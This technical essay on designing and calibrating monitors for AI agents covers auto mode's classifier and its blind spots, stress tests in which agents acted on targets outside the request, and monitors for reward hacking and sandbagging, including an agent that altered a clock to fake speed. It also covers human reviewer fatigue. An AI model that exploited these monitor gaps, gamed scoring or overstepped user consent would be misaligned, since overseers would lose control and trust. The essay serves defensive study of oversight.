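Class weighting and resampling have the same effect on a perfectly trained monitor. With a class weight, the log loss is lowest when the scored odds are *w* times the true odds, so dividing the scored odds by *w* corrects them, just as multiplying by *β* does after undersampling. The methods differ in how smoothly training runs. With a weight of 9,999, most batches contain no harmful examples, and in the others one harmful example counts about ten times as much as everything else combined. Repeating harmful examples puts some in every batch, but a monitor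 trained on the same 100 cases thousands of times may memorise them. Discarding harmless examples avoids both problems but removes unusual harmless actions, which the monitor may later mistake for harmful ones.

Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples by multiplying the log loss by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the probability the monitor gives to the correct label and γ is usually about 2. A harmless action with a score of 0.01 has only a ten-thousandth of its normal weight, while a harmful action with the same score keeps 98%. Focal loss therefore pulls scores toward 0.5. At the minimum of the loss, an action with a true probability of harm of 0.1% gets a score of about 7%, and one with a true probability of 1% gets about 15%. But an action with a true probability of 50% still gets a score of 0.5, so focal loss alone doesn't prevent default approval when the threshold is 0.5.

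The next table shows what each remedy would do in the million-action example if it left the monitor's *d′* at 3.6.

| Remedy | Calibration | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold 0.5 | Good | 78 | 7 |
| Resampling to equal numbers, threshold 0.5 | Scores too high, by a known factor | 4 | 36,000 |
| Class weight of 9,999, threshold 0.5 | Scores too high, by the same factor | 4 | 36,000 |
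| Focal loss (γ = 2), threshold 0.5 | Scores too close to 0.5 | 78 | 7 |
| Cost-sensitive reward, a miss costing 1,000 wrong blocks | No reliable probabilities | 12 | 7,300 |

The differences in misses and false alarms come entirely from the threshold. A developer who corrects the scores from any of the first four and then applies the cost-based threshold of 0.1% gets the same 12 misses and 7,300 false alarms. Rebalancing the data is meant to help the monitor learn, and the developer should choose the threshold separately.

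A cost-sensitive reward builds the threshold into the verdict, which makes the threshold harder to adjust later. It also doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning models' scores clustered near 0 and 1, because the models had usually reached a verdict in their reasoning before giving a score. Averaging the scores from several runs helped somewhat. In Canale's experiment, every trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, because all the supervised examples used that figure. A rule that let the model close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more therefore had no effect. Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training data and calculating it from the probability of the verdict, but did not test this.

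If a developer has to use standard GRPO, the mix of training cases can replace the penalty. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, approving earns a higher expected reward than flagging only when the true probability of harm is below the base rate, which produces the 36,000 false alarms in the table. For a threshold of 0.1%, about 9% of the training cases should be harmful. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that the harmful training cases resemble real ones.

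### Synthetic harmful examples

An operator with few confirmed cases of harm may have to create synthetic examples. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that monitors developed only on such examples can detect scheming. Their performance stopped improving at a similar level with both methods used to generate the examples. The examples may have been too narrow or contained superficial clues, but the similar limits could also mean that monitors which see only an agent's outward behaviour can't do much better.

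*AutoMonitor-Bench* gives a clearer warning about narrow training data. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different kinds of easily generated misbehaviour, then tested it on specification gaming in code, where a model exploits loopholes in a task instead of solving it.

| Training data | Missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49% | 35% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Insecure code | 86% | 6% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
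| Question answering with misleading cues | 7% | 89% | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| All types | 70% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show that neither narrow training set made the model much better or worse at recognising specification gaming. Training on insecure code made it approve nearly everything in that category, while training on misleading cues made it flag nearly everything. When the model trained on insecure code was tested on insecure code, its misses fell from 59% to zero and its false alarms from 29% to 3%, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the new bias toward approval.

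Supervised training can also make a monitor too cautious in general. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), heavy fine-tuning made a safety classifier flag harmless inputs more often. Developers should therefore test every version on types of harm left out of training and on ordinary harmless actions. They also need to recalibrate the scores on real actions, because a single correction factor can't account for the differences between invented cases and real ones.

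### Labels from people who rarely see harm

The discussion so far has assumed correct labels, but people who label rare events tend to miss them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew how common cancerous cells were in each block of images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

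Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further. Voting helps only when each person is right more than half the time. If seven people each independently miss a target 40% of the time, their majority misses it 29% of the time, but if each misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 71% of the time. Adding labellers therefore can't correct a bias that most of them share.

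Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Users received feedback on the third of images that had known answers. For some users, 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50% did. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

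When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the others. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, which made the two error rates much more similar. Part of the effect may come from the prizes, because users who answered yes or no competed on their accuracy on the feedback images. Someone who always said no would score 80% with the 20% feedback but only 50% with the balanced feedback.

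The best labels came from recalibrating the probabilities. For each person, the researchers fitted a straight line from the log odds of the stated probabilities to the log odds of the true answers on the feedback images. With 20% feedback, this correction alone raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. They then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image and fitted a second line to the averages. The averages were much too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. After the second correction, the crowd missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes-or-no labels, and its false alarm rate was about 3%.

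The researchers also used each set of labels to train image classifiers, which largely reproduced the labellers' errors. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the labels themselves, and those trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest. But all the classifiers were less well calibrated than the labels they learned from, so a developer should calibrate the trained model as well as the labels.

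The damage to an AI monitor depends on which harmful actions the labellers miss. If they miss half at random, the recorded probability of harm is about half the true probability at every score, and the developer can compensate by halving the threshold. If they consistently miss one kind of harm, the monitor learns to treat that kind as harmless, much as in the selective-label loop.

The recalibrated labels would still not be accurate enough for a raw stream of agent actions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 3% false alarm rate, a million actions would get about 30,000 wrong "harmful" labels and 91 correct ones. A developer should therefore use crowd labels on a sample where harm is much more common, such as the monitor's alarms and the approvals just below its threshold. A second person should then check each action the crowd labels harmful.

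## Setting up a language model as the monitor

Many operators write instructions for a general language model instead of training their own monitor. They also choose what the model reads before each verdict, and these choices can also push it toward approval. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has described both the design it chose and the alternatives it rejected. It also matters in practice because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user changed the setting.

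### What auto mode's classifier reads

Fixed rules and the exemption for file edits inside the project settle many actions before the classifier runs. For the rest, the version that Anthropic described in March 2026 gave the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests that the agent issues. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose, because an agent could argue that the user had already approved something when this was untrue. It also removed the output of tools, such as web pages and file contents, where an attacker could plant instructions. (A separate probe scans this output and warns the agent about suspicious content.)

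Anthropic also tried two other inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping when Anthropic put the prose and tool output back, possibly because the transcript became harder to read and the agent's framing influenced the verdict. When given only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison.

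Without tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a name or made it up when, for example, it cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules for what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of the systems it may trust (by default, only the current code project). It checks the action against the rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorized. Anything the agent decides by itself counts as unauthorized, and a message such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

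The classifier also has to judge what a command would do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the agent's tool call, but it can't read a script that was already in the project.

When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the whole task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's request.

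### What the second stage adds and removes

Both stages receive the same prompt except for the last instruction. Because the second stage runs only on actions the first one flagged, dividing the published rates shows what it did with them:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage flags | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Second stage blocks, of those flagged | 89% | 4.7% |
| Blocked in the end | 83% | 0.4% |

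The second stage releases 95% of the false alarms and only 11% of the correct ones. But the final detection rate is the product of the first two rows, so even a perfect second stage could not bring the miss rate below the first stage's 6.6%.

The 11% figure is rough because it comes from only five or six actions: misses on the 52 real cases rose from about three to about nine. Anthropic also tested 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders, and the second stage raised misses on those from 1.8% to 5.7%.

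In the million-action example, the first stage would flag 93 harmful actions and about 85,000 harmless ones. The second stage would then release about 10 of the harmful actions and 81,000 of the harmless ones. At the earlier costs of $10 for a false alarm and $10,000 for a miss, the second stage would save $810,000 a day in false alarms and add $104,000 a day in misses.

The result depends heavily on how much a false alarm costs. In auto mode, a wrongful block usually leads to one retry. If that costs $1, the second stage saves only $81,000 and is no longer worthwhile on these figures. However, frequent blocks also send the user back to approving actions by hand, because a session has a limit of twenty blocks. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

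Customers' block counts are weak evidence of whether the blocks were correct. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every session were harmless and had 26 checked actions.

### Why weak signs of consent pass as permission

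Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the bias described earlier, in which the classifier treats something in the conversation as consent. It could do so even when the user had only approved a similar action earlier in the session.

The base rate may help explain why this mistake persists. In the million-action example, the second stage receives about 910 harmless actions for every harmful one. In many of the harmless cases, the user did ask for the action or for something that requires it. A model that dismisses an alarm whenever it finds a sign of consent will therefore be right nearly every time, and the error will rarely show up in ordinary traffic. Long conversations make the problem worse because they contain more sentences that could pass for consent. Anthropic has not tested either explanation.

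*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that limit what agents may do, shows how much the user's words affect auto mode's decisions. To find out which calls auto mode would allow, the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose them. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others when the instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the agent), but it allowed every call it was shown when the instruction was in the user's message.

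This is partly what a user would want, since auto mode is supposed to carry out explicit requests. But it also means that the monitor can reach the wrong verdict if it misreads a request. Consent should count only if it covers the particular action, its target and its scale. "Clean up my branches" might cover deleting one old branch on a laptop, but not every matching branch on a shared server.

The operator can have the monitor block the worst actions even when the user consents to them. Anthropic has since added rules that no request can override, including one against sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such rules produce some false alarms, but they prevent the monitor from allowing these actions after misreading a message as consent.

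### The stress test with 81% misses

The much higher miss rate of 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of auto mode in April 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. A typical one asked the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where jobs with similar names belonged to other people. The other requests asked it to delete code branches, delete stored files or restart services. A fixed policy determined which targets the agent was allowed to touch, based on ticket numbers, owners and environments.

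The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them had a target outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81% (plausible range 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions.

Part of the result comes from actions that the classifier never received. The test kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the list directly, and auto mode exempts such edits because users can review them later through version control. These edits accounted for 93 actions, 51 of them unsafe. The agent made them because they worked, not to evade the monitor.

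Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70%. Subtracting the file edits from the published counts gives these results for each kind of task:

| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 30 | 6 of 17 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 35 | 1 of 2 |
| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
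| All | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Overall, the classifier blocked safe actions slightly more often than unsafe ones, so its *d′* was about zero. It did somewhat better on cancelling jobs, with a *d′* of about 0.4. It failed mostly because it could not tell safe actions from unsafe ones, not because it approved by default, so a different threshold would not have helped. It had no access to the command output that showed who owned what.

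Higher stakes made auto mode more cautious but no better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. When requests concerned live systems instead of test systems, it blocked 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12%, but also 35% of safe ones, up from 9%.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from different kinds of cases, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. Such cases are probably more obvious than average, so the 17% may be too low for harm in general. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so their figure is probably too high for ordinary work. They also ran each request once, with a single model, and used a language model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

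An operator needs to know how often its own agents face such requests. If a quarter of harmful actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the overall miss rate would be 33%.

### Showing the monitor what a command does

The text of a harmful command sometimes contains no sign of harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command that deletes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two example projects it deletes the source code. A monitor that reads only the command has to give the same verdict in both projects.

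Before deciding whether to allow a command, the monitoring system Caper saves the state of an isolated environment, runs the command there without network access and holds back the output. It then condenses the record of the run into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and passwords read. In one example, it reduced 165 kilobytes of raw records to 3.4 kilobytes. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

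Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 development tasks that an agent can easily complete in a harmful way. In the second, the harm in 102 tasks is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of these is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Caper | Six existing systems |
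|---|---|---|
| Tasks ending in harm, SABER | 6.7% | 14.8–21.2% |
| Tasks ending in harm, hidden in a tool | 7.8% | 35.3–94.1% |

Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless commands that were paired with dangerous ones, so it was not simply blocking more of everything. Monitors that relied on text tended to block both commands in a pair. When Wu and colleagues gave the monitor predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but wrongful blocks did not.

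Auto mode was one of the six systems, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't measure the version Anthropic's customers use. Caper's model also received shortened tool output, which auto mode leaves out. This may explain some of the difference.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its own environment. For the branch deletion on a shared server described at the start, its report would show an attempted connection but not which branches were lost. In such cases, it may be easier to look up a few relevant facts for the monitor. After red-teaming by Apollo Research, Anthropic began giving its classifier the state of the code project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and telling it whether code was about to go to a public or a private place. These facts inform the monitor without exposing it to everything the agent has read.

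### Sparse harm in a long input

An operator could save money by asking a model to judge many cases at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this with toxic, offensive and hateful sentences. They used three small open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models first judged each sentence separately. These are the results for toxic comments, with false alarm rates calculated from the published precision:

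| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 98% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 13% |
| Mistral | 97% | 30% |

Ghorbanpour and Fraser then gave the models numbered lists of sentences and asked them to identify the harmful ones by number. Detection was lower than with single sentences, and fell further as the harmful share of the list shrank from 50% to 5%. It also fell when the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The models generally found harm most reliably near the beginning of the list.

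Yet the number of sentences they flagged was close to the true number of harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many items are harmful, but not identify which ones.

A lower detection rate at low prevalence therefore doesn't necessarily mean lower sensitivity. Suppose 5 of 100 sentences are harmful, and a model flags 5 sentences, 2 of them correctly. Its detection rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is about 3%, which gives a *d′* of 1.6. If 50 of the 100 are harmful and it flags 50, 35 of them correctly, its detection rate rises to 70%, but its false alarm rate rises to 30% and *d′* falls to 1.0. In this example, the model misses a larger share of harmful sentences when they are rare because it requires more evidence before flagging a sentence, as people do in the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed.

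This would be a serious problem for a monitor of agents. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 99% of lists of 100 actions contain no harmful actions, and a model that adjusts to this would rarely flag anything. However, even the sparsest lists in the main experiment had 500 times that rate of harm. The models were also small, and their instructions told them not to flag a sentence when unsure, which by itself favours approval.

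*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias in longer inputs. Yang and colleagues tested seven Claude models on records of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts. In the harmful versions, the agent might pay an address with one wrong letter or split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. The monitor read the whole record and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. The researchers added irrelevant searches to lengthen the records, some to more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments).

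Above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless records almost disappeared at 50,000 tokens.

In both studies, sensitivity fell when a small amount of evidence was spread through a lot of text. When the models couldn't find the evidence, the small models, which were asked to pick out sentences, left harmful ones unflagged, while the Claude models, which were asked for a general rating, rated everything as suspicious. The Claude models' bias can still lead to default approval, because an operator who receives too many false alarms will probably raise the threshold.

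Yang and colleagues' remedy uses two models. One extracts relevant events from the record into a short ledger, and the other judges only the ledger. This raised the difference in scores to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in the longest records, although the weakest model gained little on the harder ones. The comparison favours the ledger somewhat, because the first model received separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the standard monitor had to look for suspicious behaviour in general. Operators can write such instructions only for harms they expect.

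Some models also gave no verdict at all. When records showed an agent splitting up payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate 80% to 100% of them, apparently because it took the task as a request to help launder money. The surrounding software should treat a missing verdict as an alarm, because treating it as approval would let through the records that look most criminal.

### How far the choice of model and prompt moves the errors

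*AutoMonitor-Bench* compares 22 language models on 3,010 cases, half of which are misbehaviour. The cases cover unsafe answers, unsafe code, biased reasoning and specification gaming. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less generally raised more false alarms, and the correlation between the two rates was −0.54. On the fitted line, a model with a 10% miss rate would have a false alarm rate of about 45%, or about 450,000 false alarms a day in the million-action stream.

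The correlation is only moderate, so choosing a model involves more than trading one kind of error for the other. Some models did worse than others on both measures, and an operator can rule those out however harmful each kind of error is. The tests mostly covered inexpensive models from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

The prompt also affected which errors the monitor made. When it had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported, it missed fewer open safety violations but falsely reported many more. Dangerous-looking phrases are easy to quote even when nothing is wrong. The same request did little to help the monitor detect biased reasoning, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole text rather than contained in one passage.

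In October 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more realistic test. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, and METR tested monitors on the 2,690 that people had reviewed. The monitors checked for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly. METR split long records into chunks, repeated the record's first five messages in each one so that every chunk included the task, and asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10.

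METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best monitors detected 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that the best monitor in another test needed a false alarm rate above 20% to detect 80% of hidden side tasks.

These figures may be too high for real sandbagging. METR found no natural examples of the serious kinds, so it instructed a model to produce them, and the results were often obvious. Monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent altered the computer's clock to make its program appear a thousand times faster, and the monitor scored it 0, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Most scores were close to 0 or 10, which makes it hard to set a threshold between them.

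### Choosing the set-up

A monitor that must stop actions before they run should judge one action per call. Batching saves money, but it delays the agent and can bias the model toward treating most of the list as harmless. Much of the prompt stays the same across calls, so the system can reduce the cost of separate calls by reusing earlier processing, as auto mode does between its two stages.

Some harm is visible only across several actions, such as a forbidden payment split into three parts. To catch it, the operator can have a second monitor read whole sessions after they end. If the million daily actions came from 10,000 sessions, and the 100 harmful actions were all in different sessions, a monitor with METR's rates for reward hacking would raise 87 correct alarms and 495 false ones. These 582 alarms are within the earlier budget of 1,000 alerts, although a session takes longer to review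 than an action.

How much history to include depends on the harm. For overstepping, a good starting point is the user's messages, the agent's commands, and facts about the target that the operator's own software looks up. The user's limits should appear near the beginning of every call, even late in a long session. Sandbagging, however, may leave no trace in the agent's actions. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made it worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. An operator worried about both could use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, so that a persuasive agent can't persuade both to approve.

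Yang and colleagues also cite research in which weaker models monitor stronger ones. Operators could use this approach if they don't trust their strongest model to judge agents like itself.

A second stage is worth adding when the false alarms it removes are worse in total than the harmful actions it releases. With Anthropic's rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it removes about 7,800 false alarms for each harmful action it releases, so it is worth adding if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful actions were ten times as common, it would remove only about 780 for each one released, and by the same weighting the operator would do better with the first stage alone.

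The operator can also let the second stage correct some of the first stage's approvals by sending it every action of the riskiest kinds, whatever the first stage decides. This makes more sense than checking approvals at random, which would achieve little because only about 1 in 140,000 of them is harmful. If 10,000 of the approved actions a day delete files, publish something or use passwords, sending them all adds about 12% to the 85,000 actions that the second stage already handles.

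## Keeping human reviewers attentive

The alarms that remain after every automatic stage go to people, either in a review queue or as permission prompts during a coding session. People may approve by reflex because harm is rare, because they have been at the task too long, or because most earlier alarms were false. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity closely, mainly by having people search pictures for a target.

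### How rarity raises the miss rate

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

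The miss rate can be much higher for a kind of target that almost never appears. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.)

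The prevalence that matters for reviewers is the share of harmful actions among those they read. That share is one in 10,000 in the raw stream of the million-action example, 2% among the alarms from a monitor with auto mode's error rates, and about 7% among the example monitor's top 1,000 alerts. Filtering therefore makes the reviewers' task easier as well as shorter. But each kind of harm is rarer than harm as a whole. If the harmful actions were divided evenly among 50 kinds, each kind would make up about 0.14% of the top 1,000, which is in the range where the players missed nearly three quarters of the targets.

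When targets become rare, people require more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found both effects, but prevalence did not affect sensitivity or the time people took to report a target. Eye tracking in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second effect, showing that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. A reviewer of agent actions could similarly explain away a suspicious command, or approve a long command after reading only the beginning.

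In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations between medium and low prevalence. The true average may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices, so an operator shouldn't expect expertise alone to protect its reviewers. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of cases contained targets, which is close to the rate in a filtered queue but far above the rate in a raw stream.

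### Misses that people notice a moment later

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses are hasty responses by people who did see the target. They asked 20 people to find a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
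|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When participants had a key to correct their answers, the miss rate was no higher at 2% prevalence than at 10%, and about 94% of all corrections fixed misses. Participants without the key slowed down right after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests they had often noticed it themselves. Each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition.

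Later research suggests that this explanation holds only for some tasks. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, summarise experiments in which letting people correct or confirm their answers removed the prevalence effect in simple searches but not in difficult ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also conclude that hasty key presses do not work as a general explanation. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in their study answered in under three seconds on average.

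A developer can answer a permission prompt as quickly as those participants did, but the approved command then starts running, so noticing the danger a second later may not help. Software could provide something like the correction key by holding risky commands for a few seconds after approval, with a button to cancel them. This would help only with dangers that people recognise on sight, and not with a command such as "make clean", whose effect depends on a file the reviewer hasn't read.

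### How feedback can reverse the effect

Lyu and colleagues showed people dots ranging in colour from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the next 400 did, and participants weren't told about the change. When they received feedback after every answer, they called fewer dots blue once blue became rare, and rejected some of the bluest ones. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both conditions.

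A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, gave similar results, with one exception. People who started with feedback did not become more willing to say yes when it stopped. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had learned.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to what they can observe about their own performance. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering no, suspect that they are flagging too few cases, and start to flag more readily. When they get feedback, they learn that more of their mistakes are false alarms than misses, because nearly all the cases are harmless, so they flag less readily.

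Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same in visual search. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. The 98 who got no feedback had no reliable change in their miss rate, but they made more false alarms at the lower prevalence. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with no feedback.

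Removing feedback does not reliably solve the problem, however. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed 31% of the rarest tools. This may be because they told participants before each set how common tools would be, so participants could expect few tools without learning this from their mistakes.

Reviewers of AI agents also get lopsided feedback. If they stop a harmless action, the work halts and somebody may complain, but if they approve a harmful one, they may find out weeks later or never. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that an operator that passes on every complaint but has no way to report misses will teach its reviewers to approve. The operator can correct this by also giving reviewers feedback on cases known to be harmful.

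### Time on task and wandering attention

People often get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with brief signals, where a moment's inattention can cause a miss. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening tasks are different because the image stays until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a developer whose attention has drifted can still read it properly, but can just as easily click yes without doing so.

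Rarity itself may cause attention to drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially in the 10% group. Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

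Dewis and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their title. They think rarity makes minds wander and probably also has some direct effect, since the models without a direct effect often fitted only slightly better than those with one. The evidence also rests on self-reports, and people who sensed they had just answered badly may have been more likely to say they were distracted. The researchers withheld feedback to reduce this risk.

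Mind wandering slightly slowed participants' answers when no target was present, whereas ending a search early makes such answers faster. An operator that checks only for suspiciously quick approvals would therefore miss reviewers who look at a command for a while but are thinking about something else.

### False alarms and switched-off prompts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many of them have been false. It is hard to separate from the prevalence effect because every harmless action in a queue of warnings is a false alarm, so the share of false alarms rises as the share of harmful actions falls. In both cases reviewers learn that harm is uncommon, but in alert fatigue they also learn that the monitor's warnings mean little. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the share of harmful cases fixed and presenting the same cases to one group as warnings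 and to another as routine checks.

At 2% precision, a reviewer who reads 50 alerts a day sees about one real case. A reviewer who dismisses every alert unread is right 98% of the time and saves five hours of work. The same incentive leads a trained monitor to approve everything. Better precision would show reviewers more real cases and make dismissing everything less accurate. In the example monitor's top 1,000, a reviewer reading 50 alerts a day would see three or four real cases.

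Many Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule, including 5% who let every shell command run and another 43% who had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent to allowing every command. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Fatigue from frequent prompts is a plausible explanation, but some users may have preferred to work without them from the start.

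Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the two rates do not measure the same thing. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, and most commands in permission prompts are probably safe and routine. Someone who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97% of them.

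### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 trial, introduced at the start, directly measured whether people caught a planted command. A research vendor recruited the paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the planted command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

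The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published totals also show how the decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 15% of the harmful commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have stopped about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6% and brought back nearly all the approval prompts.

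The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits all three explanations for reflexive approval, because each additional prompt took time, was harmless and interrupted the tester needlessly. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline could also reflect differences between people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster or worked on different tasks.

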